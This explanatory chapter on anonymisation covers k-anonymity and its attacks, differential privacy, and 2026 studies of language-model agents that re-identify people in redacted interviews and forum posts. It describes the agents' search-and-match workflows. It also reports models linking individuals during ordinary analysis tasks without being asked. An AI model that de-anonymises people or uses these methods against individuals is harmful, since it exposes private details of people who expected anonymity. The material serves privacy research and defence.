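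Their defence adapts ensemble prompting, where the service typically divides the examples among several prompts and combines the answers, so that no single example has much effect. This substantially reduced the leak from the weighted-average attack. When the examples only have to show the model the format of the task, a bank can avoid the problem more easily by inventing them.

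## What k-anonymity guarantees against an attacker with prior knowledge

A bank that wants to show customers real records can blur them first. The CF-K algorithm, for example, widened Fiona's age to a range, so that the age, sex and city in her record fit three women in the bank's data: Fiona, Gina and Ingrid, who are all aged 24 to 27 and live in Antwerp. The other details are still Fiona's own: she is single, earns $60,000 and was accepted by the model. The blurred record is k-anonymous with k = 3, but how well it hides Fiona depends on what the reader already knows about the three women.

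### What the rule requires

*k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) shows why deleting names is not enough. An agency that buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees had given researchers a copy of its medical data on about 135,000 employees and relatives, and sold another copy to industry. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, where Governor William Weld lived, for $20. Six people on the list shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and he was the only one of those three in his ZIP code. The medical data also contained birth date, sex and ZIP code, so Sweeney could use them to find his diagnoses and prescriptions.

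k-anonymity blocks this kind of matching. A table satisfies the rule if every combination of quasi-identifier values that occurs in it occurs at least k times. Anyone who matches the table against a voter list on those attributes then finds at least k rows that could belong to a person, or none. The guarantee holds only if the data holder has correctly identified every attribute that outsiders can look up. Sweeney concedes that the holder cannot always know what each recipient knows, and suggests policies and contracts to cover the gap.

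The rule also does not apply to the private columns. The paper's example is a 2-anonymous table of 11 patients in five groups, and in two of those groups every patient has the same complaint. Anyone who knows that a certain black woman, born in 1965 and living in the matching area, is in the table learns that she has hypertension, even without knowing which of two rows is hers. This is called a homogeneity attack. *The Hardness and Approximation Algorithms for L-Diversity* (2009) explains that raising k does not rule it out, because the rule places no condition on the private values, so even a group of 50 people can share a diagnosis.

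Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed l-diversity to prevent this. In its simplest form, every group must contain at least l different private values. A stricter form lets no value take up more than 1/l of a group. A third form uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the values are spread:

−Σ p(s) log p(s) ≥ log l

Here p(s) is the share of the group that has private value s. The left side equals log l when l values are equally common, and is lower when one of them dominates.

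Diverse values can still reveal a lot if they are close together. If the incomes in a group are $60,000, $61,000 and $62,000, a neighbour who knows someone is in the group learns their income to within $2,000. Rare values cause another problem. Suppose 1% of the patients in a table have HIV, but half of one group do. The group is 2-diverse because it has two equally common values, yet a reader's estimate that any given member has HIV rises from 1% to 50%. According to *On the Complexity of t-Closeness Anonymization and Related Problems* (2013), Ninghui Li and colleagues designed t-closeness to fix both weaknesses. It requires the distribution of private values in each group to be within a distance t of their distribution in the whole table, so that learning someone's group reveals little more than the table's overall statistics.

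### When one chance in k is wrong

It is tempting to read k-anonymity as a promise that an attacker has at most one chance in k of picking the right person. That is true only if the attacker finds all k people equally likely. Every candidate fits the blurred quasi-identifiers, so these do not favour anyone, and the attacker's earlier knowledge decides the odds:

P(i | record) = pᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ

The sum runs over everyone in the group. The prior pᵢ is the weight the attacker gives person i based on what they already know, including how well the record's private values fit that person. If all the weights are equal, the result is 1/k.

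For Fiona's blurred record, the probabilities change as follows:

| What the attacker knows | Fiona | Gina | Ingrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only age, sex and city | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Gina is married | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Gina is married and the bank refused Ingrid | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Once the attacker has ruled out Gina, the two remaining women are both single and both earn $60,000. The attacker can correctly assign these values to either woman without knowing which record is hers. An attacker who has only Lisa's explanation can't be sure of this, because it shows only one woman's values. If the bank had published its whole table in this form, the attacker would see both remaining rows and be certain. The three rows contain two different incomes, so the group passes the simplest test of 2-diversity, but one fact about Gina lets the attacker narrow it to two rows with the same private values. *A-COMPASS*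 (2026), a formal analysis of anonymity in published tables, classifies this as a background knowledge attack.

The explanation describes someone the model accepts, so an attacker who knows that Ingrid was refused can rule her out. An attacker can know such things without investigating. Gina and Ingrid each know that the record isn't their own, which leaves each of them with two candidates instead of three. If they share what they know, they can identify the record as Fiona's.

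Even uncertain prior knowledge can make one candidate more likely than the others. Suppose a colleague thinks there is a 30% chance that Fiona is single, earns $60,000 and got the loan, but an 8% chance for Ingrid and 2% for Gina. If the bank was equally likely to use any of the three records, the probability that the record shown is Fiona's is 0.30/0.40, or 75%. A larger group does not necessarily help. If the colleague's estimates were 50% for one candidate and 1% for each of nine others, the probability that the record belongs to the first candidate would be 85%, even though k is 10.

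Knowledge about one person can also change an attacker's estimate for another. In an example from *Worst-Case Background Knowledge for Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing* (2007), Alice knows which groups in a medical table contain Charlie and Hannah, and at first gives Charlie a 2/5 chance of having flu. Her estimate rises to 10/19 when she considers that Hannah has had a flu shot and Charlie has not. This follows if Hannah's initial chance is also 2/5, independent of Charlie's, and Alice rules out the case where only Hannah has flu. That case had a probability of 2/5 × 3/5 = 0.24, so Charlie's chance becomes 0.40/0.76. l-diversity is meant for attackers who know that a person does *not* have some condition, and does not cover inferences from one person to another.

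An attacker who doesn't know who the bank's customers are must also consider every other matching woman in Antwerp. Sweeney had earlier defined a broader rule, k-map, under which a record must match k people in the outside world. A data holder can rarely check that because it cannot see everyone else's data, so k-anonymity counts matches within the released table instead. This makes k-anonymity stricter than necessary against strangers, but it protects much less against people who know the borrowers.

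### Several blurred records of the same person

Even an attacker who starts by treating every record in the group as equally likely to be the target's can narrow the group by combining releases. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, give the example of Alice, a 28-year-old whose employer knows that she recently visited two hospitals. Both hospitals publish anonymised patient data. In the first table, four rows could be hers, and the conditions listed in them are AIDS, heart disease and viral infection. In the second, six rows could be hers, and the conditions are AIDS, tuberculosis, flu and cancer. Only AIDS appears in both sets, so the employer learns her diagnosis even though the first table is 4-anonymous and the second is 6-anonymous.

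Ganta and colleagues tested this on two census datasets, Adult and IPUMS. From each, they drew two samples that had 5,000 people in common, anonymised the samples separately, and treated occupation as the private attribute. With k = 5, combining the two releases left only one possible occupation for about 12% of the shared people in Adult and about 60% in IPUMS. It left at most four possibilities for more than 60% of them in Adult and about 95% in IPUMS. Adult has only 14 occupations, compared with 247 in IPUMS, so two groups in Adult often have several in common by chance.

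Adding l-diversity or t-closeness reduced the damage but did not prevent it, because two diverse lists can still share only one value. Both rules also made the data much vaguer. In IPUMS with k = 10, the average group grew from 45 people to about 450 under l-diversity and nearly 1,300 under t-closeness. These results assume that the attacker knows who is in both releases and can find each person's group. Ganta and colleagues acknowledge that the designers of these rules did not intend them for organisations that publish independently.

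A service that explains its decisions can have this problem within a single organisation, since every explanation is a new release. Suppose the bank uses Fiona's record for two customers and blurs it differently each time. Lisa's version describes a woman aged 24 to 27 in Antwerp, which fits Fiona, Gina and Ingrid. The other customer's version describes a man or woman aged 23 to 25 in Antwerp or Brussels, which fits Fiona and two men in the bank's data, Alfred (25) and Boris (23). Only Fiona fits both descriptions, even though each explanation is 3-anonymous.

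To combine the two explanations, the customers must realise that both describe the same person. CF-K makes this easier because it leaves private values exact. If both explanations mention a single person earning $60,000, that might be a coincidence, but if both give an income of $61,384, they almost certainly describe the same person. Sweeney describes the same weakness in tables, where an attacker can join two releases on the patients' medical problems. She offers two remedies: the data holder can treat everything it has already released as a quasi-identifier, or derive every later release from the first.

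The second remedy suits the bank better. The bank would blur each record once, save the result and show that version to every customer. Otherwise CF-K's random choices could produce a different version each time, and an attacker who saw several could rule out anyone who didn't fit them all. If each version hid Fiona among nine people drawn at random from 100 similar borrowers, on average only 0.8 of the nine would also fit a second version, and 0.07 would fit a third as well. CF-K prefers the most similar people, so its groups probably overlap more and the number who fit every version would fall more slowly.

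Even if the bank saves a blurred version of the records, it will eventually have to blur them again, because borrowers join and leave and a retrained model may accept different people. Another lender may also hold Fiona's file and blur it in its own way, and neither lender can check the other's explanations. Differential privacy protects better against an attacker who combines these versions, as a later section explains.

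### Recovering blurred values

All the attacks so far use something that the anonymiser left exact. A cautious data holder could therefore treat every column as a quasi-identifier. No separate private column would then be left to read, and l-diversity and t-closeness would be equivalent to k-anonymity. *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) shows that even this can fail, because its downcoding attacks partly undo the blurring.

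The attacks exploit the fact that a good anonymiser hides no more than it must, so that the data stays useful. Suppose a table lists two old people and hides whether each is rich. If both were rich, or neither was, the anonymiser could have shown this without making either of them stand out. An attacker can therefore infer that one is rich and the other isn't. Similarly, if a tool never widens an age range further than necessary, the range "24 to 27" reveals that the group includes someone aged 24 and someone aged 27.

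Unusual people are especially exposed. If one of ten otherwise similar borrowers has several extreme values, the anonymiser has to widen the range for all ten in each column where that borrower is extreme, but can leave narrower ranges in the other columns. An attacker who knows how such data are generally distributed can therefore infer from the widths of the ranges which of the borrower's values are unusual, without knowing any outside facts about anyone.

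Cohen proves that for some kinds of data with many columns, this attack works against every anonymiser that uses a fixed hierarchy of categories, such as city, country and continent, and never generalises more than necessary. With near certainty, the attacker can narrow the values in at least three eighths of the columns for a constant fraction of the records. A second proof, using more contrived data, covers every column of every record.

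These results refute the idea that k-anonymity always protects people once every column counts as a quasi-identifier, but they don't show how often it fails in practice. Cohen constructed the data for the proofs, did not test real anonymisation software, and knew of no package that guarantees minimal blurring. The theorems do not directly apply to CF-K, because it builds its ranges from individual people's values instead of a fixed hierarchy. Its ranges can still reveal the values at their endpoints.

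### The edX students

Cohen's other attack was on real data. The online learning platform edX had published records of 476,532 students and 16 courses, with k = 5. For each course, the anonymisers treated a student's sex, birth year, country, enrolment and number of forum posts as a quasi-identifier, and they treated the list of courses a student took as a 17th. They made the data 5-anonymous for each of the 17 quasi-identifiers separately, but not for all of them together, although they accepted that every attribute involved might be public.

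Taken together, the attributes made 7.1% of the students unique. But many students had left out their sex, birth year or education, and a record with a blank birth year could belong to people of many ages. So Cohen also counted the students who stayed unique when each blank could stand for any value.

| What the attacker knows | Unique students | Unique even allowing for blanks |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 combinations | 33,925 | 9,125 |
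| An acquaintance: sex, birth year, location, courses taken | 31,797 | 7,108 |
| An employer: sex, birth year, location, education, certificates earned | 5,542 | 732 |
| A classmate: number of forum posts in each course | 120 | 120 |

Only 16,224 students had earned a certificate, so the unique students in the employer's row make up about a third of them. Of the 732 in the last column, 333 had failed at least one course. A job applicant would list the certificates on a CV and leave out the failures, but an employer with the edX data could find them.

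Cohen tried this with a one-month LinkedIn subscription that cost $119.95. He chose 135 students with distinctive certificates and complete personal details, searched for each by hand, and found matching profiles for three students, each of whom had failed to complete at least one course. He was roughly 90% to 95% confident in the matches but could not confirm them, because his university's ethics board told him not to contact the students. After he reported the problem, Harvard and MIT replaced the dataset with a heavily redacted one.

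Three out of 135 is a low yield. Many students presumably don't list their courses on LinkedIn, and Cohen could see only some of the profiles. The figures for unique students count the people an attacker could recognise with the right information, which is often hard to obtain.

The list of courses in the dataset was supposed to be 5-anonymous, but 245 students had a combination of courses that nobody else had. Cohen suspects that the anonymisers first grouped students by their courses and then deleted rows to meet the other requirements, which left some groups too small. The bank could make the same mistake if it saved a blurred version of Fiona's record and later deleted Gina's file.

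### The case for k-anonymity

The edX release is a strong counterexample to the arguments of k-anonymity's defenders, including the health-data researcher Khaled El Emam. They argue that the well-known re-identifications involved data that had not been properly anonymised, and they trust experts to judge which information is publicly available. Harvard professors with expertise in privacy oversaw the edX release, lawyers guided the choice of method, and the team documented its analysis. Yet the team left certificates out of the quasi-identifiers at a time when edX and LinkedIn were working together to let students display them.

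A better defence is that privacy law does not require protection against every possible attacker. One route in HIPAA, the US health privacy rule, lets a data holder release health data if a qualified expert finds that the risk of re-identification is "very small" and documents why. The rule sets no numerical threshold, so the expert has to choose one, and group size is a convenient scale for doing so. Guidance from the US Department of Education, which edX followed when it chose k = 5, describes three as the absolute minimum and suggests five or ten for more protection. If all candidates are equally likely, these sizes limit the chance of a correct match to 33%, 20% and 10%.

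Equal weights are a reasonable assumption when the recipients don't know the people in the data. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), gives such a case. A research institute holds a table of patients' diagnoses. Anyone who knew that a patient was in the table, and knew the patient's sex, birth year and partial postcode, could link the diagnosis to that patient. But the institute's staff never met the patients and have no list of who took part. The institute restricts access, prevents copying, and considers it extremely unlikely that a leak would reach someone who knows that a particular patient is included. In these circumstances, a group of ten may hide a patient well.

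A bank that explains its refusals is in almost the opposite position, because anyone, including Fiona's colleagues and neighbours, can become a recipient by applying for a loan, and the bank cannot take an explanation back. It could forbid customers to identify anyone, but the EDPB treats such contract terms only as a complement to technical measures. A hospital that shows blurred cases to its own doctors is closer to the research institute, except that some of those doctors may have treated the patients.

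### European tests of anonymity

Since 2014, European guidance has used three tests of anonymity, which are whether someone can use the data to single out a person, link records about that person, or infer information about them. The EDPB's draft update of July 2026 keeps all three but renames singling out "record isolation", according to McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*. Data that pass all three tests are anonymous, and data that fail one may still be anonymous if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for everyone who might realistically obtain them. The EDPB includes friends, colleagues and neighbours among these people, so the bank would have to take account of what Gina and Ingrid know. The EDPB also recommends checking periodically whether anonymised data are still anonymous, and expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of re-identifying people.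 In *EDPS v SRB*, in September 2025, the Court of Justice confirmed that data without names can stop being personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone, as Wery reports in *Pseudonymisation* (2025). Even if Fiona's blurred record is anonymous for Lisa, Fiona's file remains personal data for the bank. The Court also held that when an organisation collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive the data, even if the recipient cannot identify them. This suggests that the bank would have to warn Fiona that other customers may see a version of her record.

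## Language models that re-identify people in anonymised text

Several studies from 2026 measure how well AI agents re-identify people, and at what cost. An agent here is a language model that can search the web and work through a task in several steps. Most of the studies concern interviews, forum posts and other text with the names removed.

Suppose the bank's chatbot quotes an old letter from which the bank has deleted the name, address and account number. The writer is a woman from near Antwerp who restores church organs and missed two loan payments after her workshop flooded. A list of quasi-identifiers would include her sex, age and town, but probably not her trade or the flood. A language model can use all of these as clues. It can also roughly estimate how few people restore organs, and with web search it can look for workshops in the area and check each candidate against the rest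 of the letter. A patient investigator could do the same, but using a model costs little enough to try this on every letter in the store.

### Estimating how many people fit a description

The number of people who fit a description is the population n multiplied by a chain of probabilities:

k = n × P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Each x is one detail, and each probability takes the earlier details into account. If two million people live in the region, one in 100,000 restores organs, and a tenth of those restorers are women, about two people fit the letter before anyone considers the flood.

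In *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) had language models do this calculation for Reddit posts and chatbot conversations. Their method, BRANCH, makes the model put the details in a sensible order, estimate each probability separately and multiply the results. With OpenAI's o3-mini, 73% of the estimates were within a factor of five of the human annotators' value, compared with 59% when the same model reasoned step by step without BRANCH. Without BRANCH, the model often treated related traits as independent. For example, it used the general rate of social anxiety (10%) for someone who is autistic, when the rate among autistic people is about 50%. Some errors were very large, such as an estimate of 2.5 million people for a post that fitted only one.

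Zheng and colleagues want to warn people before they post, but an attacker could use the same estimates to choose which records to pursue. Even when only one person fits a record (k = 1), the attacker must already know someone who fits, or find a public trace of them, to identify that person.

### From attributes to names

In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models can use people's online writing to infer where they live, what work they do and how much they earn. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, credit them with observing that the models use the same clues as a skilled investigator and mainly reduce the cost. Yuntao Du and colleagues later built a system of four agents that extracted such attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy, but the researchers still searched LinkedIn by hand to find the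 account holders' names. The 2026 studies automate that step.

### The Anthropic interviews

On 4 December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked people how they use AI at work. Anthropic had redacted some details. The interviewer asked each of the 125 scientists among the participants to describe a recent project from first idea to final result, and their answers often resembled the summary of a paper.

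Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a model to select the 24 scientists who seemed to discuss published work in their interviews. An agent then searched for matching publications and rated its confidence in each match. It gave seven interviews its highest rating, and Li accepted six of these after comparing the transcripts with the publications. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Some of the matches were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have one author, whereas a paper with several authors only narrows the search to a team.

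Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists from the same dataset. Their agent named 11 people, but the researchers rejected two of these matches because the transcript contradicted the named person's academic profile. The other nine give a recall (the share of the 33 scientists identified) of 27% and a precision (the share of named people who were correct) of 82%. Both figures depend on the researchers' own judgement of which matches were correct, because they had no list of participants. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also reports matching six scientists, but nobody can tell whether they are the same six that Li found.

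Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, used an agent to try to identify the people in all 1,250 interviews. The first pass produced 124 confident answers, but 60 of them pointed to Anthropic's dataset rather than a person. Wen and Li then repeated the searches and kept only the people whom the agent named consistently, which left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. Repeating the searches removes random errors, but not any mistake the agent makes every time.

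The often-quoted figures "six out of 24" and "nine out of 33" therefore cover only scientists who had talked about identifiable work. Six and nine scientists are 5% and 7% of all 125.

Li told Anthropic about the attack the day after the release. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying information if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li points out that the interviewer had assured the general workforce group that nothing they said would be personally attributed to them. Some of the scientists expressed doubts about their technical skills or criticised colleagues, which they might not have done under their own names.

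### Hacker News and Reddit

Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so their identities were known. A model summarised each person's posts and removed names, usernames and links, and the agent then searched the web for the person. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%, and mostly gave no name for the rest. Each profile cost $1 to $4. On two smaller groups of Reddit users, recall was 25% to 52% and precision 72% to 90%.

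People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues accept that most pseudonymous users would be harder to find. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to stay the same for more careful users, but precision would still fall. The agent named the wrong person for about 7% of the group, so if it correctly identified only 7% of a more careful group, half of the names it gave would be wrong.

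They also built a cheaper attack that matches two collections of profiles without searching the web. A model extracts facts about each person, a search shortlists similar profiles from the other collection, and a stronger model chooses one and gives its confidence. The attacker ignores matches below a chosen confidence. The table shows recall when 99% of the accepted matches are correct.

| Task | Candidates | Older method | Language models |
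|---|---|---|---|
| Find a LinkedIn user's Hacker News account | 89,000 | 0.1% | 45% |
| Match a Reddit user's comments across a one-year gap | 10,000 | About 0% | About 33% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts in different film communities | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |

The older method comes from an attack on Netflix ratings and needs structured data. For the first task, the researchers had to reduce each person to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as cities and programming languages, which discards most of what people write. The comparison therefore shows mainly that language models can use text that older software could not.

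People who write more are much easier to re-identify. In the film test, at 90% precision, the attack identified 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

In the table, everyone has a match among the candidates. An attacker who looks for a whole town's residents on one forum would find that most have no account there. If a share π of the targets have a match, the earlier formula for precision gains a term for wrong matches:

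precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

where TPR is the recall, FMR is the share of people with a match for whom the attack picks someone else, and FPIR is the share of people without a match for whom it names anyone at all. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a simpler version of their attack would still find 9% of matchable Reddit users at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. To achieve that, it could name someone for at most one in a million people without a match. The test included only 5,000 such people, so it cannot measure a rate that low. If the true rate were one in 5,000, precision would be about 4%.

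### Linkage that nobody asked for

In the attacks described so far, someone was trying to identify people. Ko and colleagues asked whether an agent might identify people during ordinary work, for example when an analyst wants to know whether customers who write reviews also spend more.

The researchers generated 60 pairs of small tables, one anonymised and one with customer identifiers. Each table had ten people, and only one person appeared in both. The tables shared five columns, including two with rare values. The researchers gave each pair to three models with three different requests, and counted how often the model identified the person who appeared in both tables.

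| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular customer | 72% | 85% | 98% |
| Ordinary analysis, with an instruction to protect privacy | 5% | 0% | 7% |

With so few rows and only one person in common, a simple database query could probably find the match too. The test is therefore better evidence of how readily the models link people than of how skilfully they do it. That still matters to the bank, because an employee who asks an assistant to compare anonymised complaints with customer files might receive a name without wanting one.

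The privacy instruction lowered the models' completion rate on ordinary analyses by 5 to 10 percentage points. When the user asked about a particular customer, Claude's completion rate fell from 99% to 45%, and GPT-5's fell from 87% to 82%.

Ko and colleagues' rerun of the Netflix attack is a better test of skill. The agent had to find one person among 1,000 from a few film ratings with slightly wrong scores and dates. With eight ratings, the models and the older software all succeeded at least 97% of the time, so an attacker gains little accuracy from a language model when structured data has plenty of detail. With two ratings, GPT-5 found 79% of people, the older software found 56% to 60%, and Claude found 53%.

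The gain is clearer when there is no list of candidates. Ko and colleagues selected 40 search histories, released by AOL in 2006, that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web search named ten people whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence. It also identified one person, a member of the research group, from 30 masked ChatGPT conversations.

### What web search adds

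Wen and Li wanted interviews like Anthropic's, but with subjects whose identities they knew. They selected 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users answer questions about their lives, and collected facts from the web pages those people had linked to. A language model then used some of those facts to write an invented interview with each person, without naming anyone. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones.

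The five best of 15 model configurations identified 47% to 48% of the subjects. An answer counted as correct if any of the names in it was right, and some models offered several, so these figures overstate how often an attacker would know which name was right. But the models also rated their confidence, and for six of the configurations, between 89% and 97% of the names rated as highly confident were correct.

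Four models ran both with and without web search. Two of them, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, are Chinese models that anyone can download. Kimi K3 made correct high-confidence identifications for 39% of subjects with search and 12% without, and GLM-5.3 Flash did so for 35% and 6%. Even without search, more than 93% of high-confidence answers were correct. For these two models, search mostly increased the number of people identified and hardly changed the accuracy of high-confidence answers.

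Three of the downloadable models identified 15% to 28% of subjects from memory alone, counting answers at any confidence. Kimi often put the right name into its first search, before it had received any results. Blocking web access would therefore not protect people whom the model can identify from memory. For everyone else, the hard part is finding the right page. Once the subject's name had appeared in the search results, the models identified the person 91% of the time, but even the most successful configuration retrieved the name for only 53% of subjects.

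These people had introduced themselves in public and linked to pages about themselves, so they are far easier to find than a typical bank customer. On average, the models confidently and correctly identified 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A professor's employer, research topic and publications are indexed and together identify one person, while many actors share the credits for the same film. Wen and Li matched only 3.4% of real interviews, which also suggests that people are easier to identify when more distinguishing information about them is public, although they used a smaller model and stricter rules for the interviews.

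People are also hard to identify in court rulings. Lermen and colleagues report that in earlier research, even the best models of the time did poorly at identifying people in anonymised legal documents, although they did well on Wikipedia pages with the names removed. An organ restorer with a website is easier to identify than a warehouse worker without one, even if their letters contain equally unusual details.

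### Anonymising text with a language model

Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 of their interviews, each of which at least one model had solved. The table shows the average success of 12 model configurations.

| Defence | Subjects identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Mask names, places and similar terms | 62% |
| Mask them, then paraphrase | 46% |
| Delete passages that resemble those used in earlier attacks | 35% |
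| Replace identifying details with false ones | 34% |
| Tell the attacking model not to identify anyone | 22% |

Masking is the standard way to anonymise text, but at least one model still identified 85% of the subjects after masking. Most of the clues are in ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a date. False details protected the subjects better, though some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. A bank could hardly use false details in an explanation, because it would be giving the customer invented evidence.

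The privacy instruction has the lowest figure, but it does not protect against an attacker, who writes the instructions and can run a downloaded model. It could help with an employer's own assistant, though the assistant may still find a name and withhold it. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had retrieved it, and many answers still described the person in enough detail for someone else to search for them.

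*AURA*, a method from May 2026, uses language models to rewrite the text. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, describe three stages:

1. A model with web search reads the text and lists the details that could identify this particular person, in addition to eight standard attributes such as age and occupation.
2. A model rewrites the text repeatedly until it can no longer infer those details. The passages it has changed become blanks in the original.
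3. A model writes several sets of replacements for the blanks. The program keeps the set that reveals least, and uses the amount of useful content only to break ties.

They tested it on 53 of the Anthropic interviews that an earlier attack had linked to a person or small group, with three models that could search the web as attackers. To measure usefulness, they paired facts about each interviewee's background with facts about what the person said, and counted how many pairs a reader could still recover. Presidio is Microsoft's masking tool, and DP-MLM replaces words under a form of differential privacy.

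| Method | Interviews re-identified, out of 53 | Useful pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 96% |
| One detailed request to a language model | 23–33 | 97% |
| One short request to a language model | 11–18 | 87% |
| Earlier anonymiser by Staab and colleagues | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA, adapted to each interview | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| DP-MLM, ε = 140 | 4–10 | 59% |
| DP-MLM, ε = 10 | 0 | 0% |

AURA allowed fewer re-identifications than the earlier anonymiser and kept more of the content. Readers could still recover at least 96% of what people had said about their work, so what was lost was mainly detail about who they were. That loss may be acceptable in a study of attitudes to AI. But a medical case may be relevant because of the patient's age, history and occupation.

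Seven of 53 is still 13%, and the attackers did not include the newest models in Wen and Li's study. Li and colleagues state that AURA offers no formal guarantee, such as k-anonymity. Nobody can withdraw a published transcript or a shared scan when a better attacker appears, but a bank that keeps rewritten letters in its retrieval store can rewrite them again.

### Does a k-anonymous record fall too?

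Redaction had removed names and other obvious identifiers from the interviews, posts and chat logs in these studies, but the remaining details often fitted only one person. The studies show that nobody can list all the quasi-identifiers in a text in advance, because even a research method or a taste in films can serve as one. The texts were not k-anonymous, so the studies do not show that an attacker can single out one of k people whose released details are the same.

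Lermen and colleagues write that k-anonymity and differential privacy assume attackers who use direct matching or statistical queries. This is wrong for differential privacy, whose limit applies whatever method the attacker uses, and only partly right for k-anonymity. If three people have the same age range, sex and city, a language model can't use those facts to tell them apart any better than a person can.

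The model can help with everything else in the record. Fiona's blurred explanation fits three women but still gives her exact income. Suppose it is $61,384. Public employers often publish their pay scales, so an agent might match the figure to a nurse's salary after six years of service, and a search might show that only one of the three women is a nurse. The three women would then no longer be equally likely to be Fiona. A colleague's knowledge has the same effect, but here the attacker need not have met her. If there were no public information about any of the women, each would remain equally likely.

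Cho and Lee, in *Re-Identification of K-Anonymized Data Using the Gemini Model's Operational Line*, generated an artificial k-anonymous dataset with k = 2 and attacked it with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which re-identified 2.8% of it. When they replaced the sensitive values with broader categories, the model re-identified none. They conclude that statistical anonymity is no longer enough, but this is weak evidence for such a broad claim. An attacker who already knew the two candidates for a record would be right half the time by guessing, so 2.8% must measure something stricter than a best guess. The people in the dataset were also invented and have no public trace, so the test leaves out the agent's main advantage. The fall to zero does support broadening the sensitive values as well as the quasi-identifiers.

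Other work on structured data does not settle the question. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) describes AI agents as a scalable threat to mobility data, but fine-grained records of where someone has been are very different from a generalised table. The tables Ko and colleagues used had rare values in the shared columns, and k-anonymity is meant to remove such values.

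None of these studies tests generalised explanations such as those from CF-K. A researcher could test them with volunteers who agree to let an agent try to identify them. The agent would receive each generalised explanation and the names of the k people who fit it, first with only the quasi-identifiers, then with the private values added, and finally with web search too. Random guessing would be right one time in k. Any improvement from adding the private values would come from the model's general knowledge about people, and any further improvement from search would come from what the volunteers have left online.

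## Differential privacy for explanations and retrieved text

The protection that k-anonymity gives Fiona weakens as an attacker learns more about the other people who fit her record. Differential privacy (DP) instead limits how much her record can affect anything the system outputs. A system M that uses some randomness is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

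Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

At the bank, D could be the loan files with Fiona's record and D′ the same files without it. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so her record can make an output at most 10.5% more likely, plus δ, a small allowance for outputs that break the limit.

Two properties make the definition practical. Under the post-processing property, anything computed from a private output without reading the data again has the same guarantee. The combined ε of several outputs is also at most the sum of their individual values, so two explanations at ε = 1 together have an ε of at most 2.

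### What the attacker already knows

Suppose an attacker knows every other file at the bank and thinks there is a 10% chance that Fiona's is there too. After seeing an explanation, the attacker updates the odds:

odds after = odds before × Pr[explanation | Fiona in the data] / Pr[explanation | Fiona not in the data]

If δ is zero, the fraction is at most e^ε. With ε = 1, the odds can rise from 1:9 (10%) to at most 2.7:9 (23%). A language model that had found Fiona's post about her new loan might start at 90%, and the explanation could raise that to at most 96%. The post raises the starting probability, but the explanation can still multiply the odds by at most e^ε. A k-anonymous record has no such limit, because a few facts about Gina and Ingrid can turn it into a full disclosure.

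DP doesn't stop an attacker from learning about Fiona through facts about the whole population. If the bank's data show that nurses with six years' service earn about $61,000, anyone who knows that Fiona is such a nurse can estimate her income. The estimate would be just as accurate if she had never borrowed from the bank. The classifiers that predicted race from feature attributions used correlations of this kind, and private training is meant to preserve them. A language model also learns many such facts from its own training data.

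Private training also leaves out the person who asks, because, as Oksuz and colleagues point out, it protects only the training records.

### Why a private system cannot show real records

Suppose the bank explains decisions only with real records, and nobody else's record is identical to Fiona's. If her file is removed, the system can't show it, so the probability on the right-hand side of the definition is zero:

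Pr[system shows Fiona's record | D] ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ = δ

*From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) makes this argument about chatbots that display retrieved documents, and it holds for any exemplar. Raising ε doesn't help, because ε drops out. If the system always shows Fiona's record to Lisa, δ has to be 1, and every system satisfies the definition when δ is 1. Picking at random from several real records doesn't help either, since each record can still appear with a probability of at most δ.

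The bank cannot choose a large δ either. A system that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition, even with ε = 0. With 200,000 records and a δ of one in 1,000, it would publish about 200 of them. A sensible δ is therefore far smaller than one divided by the number of people, and with a δ that small, the system would almost never show a given exemplar.

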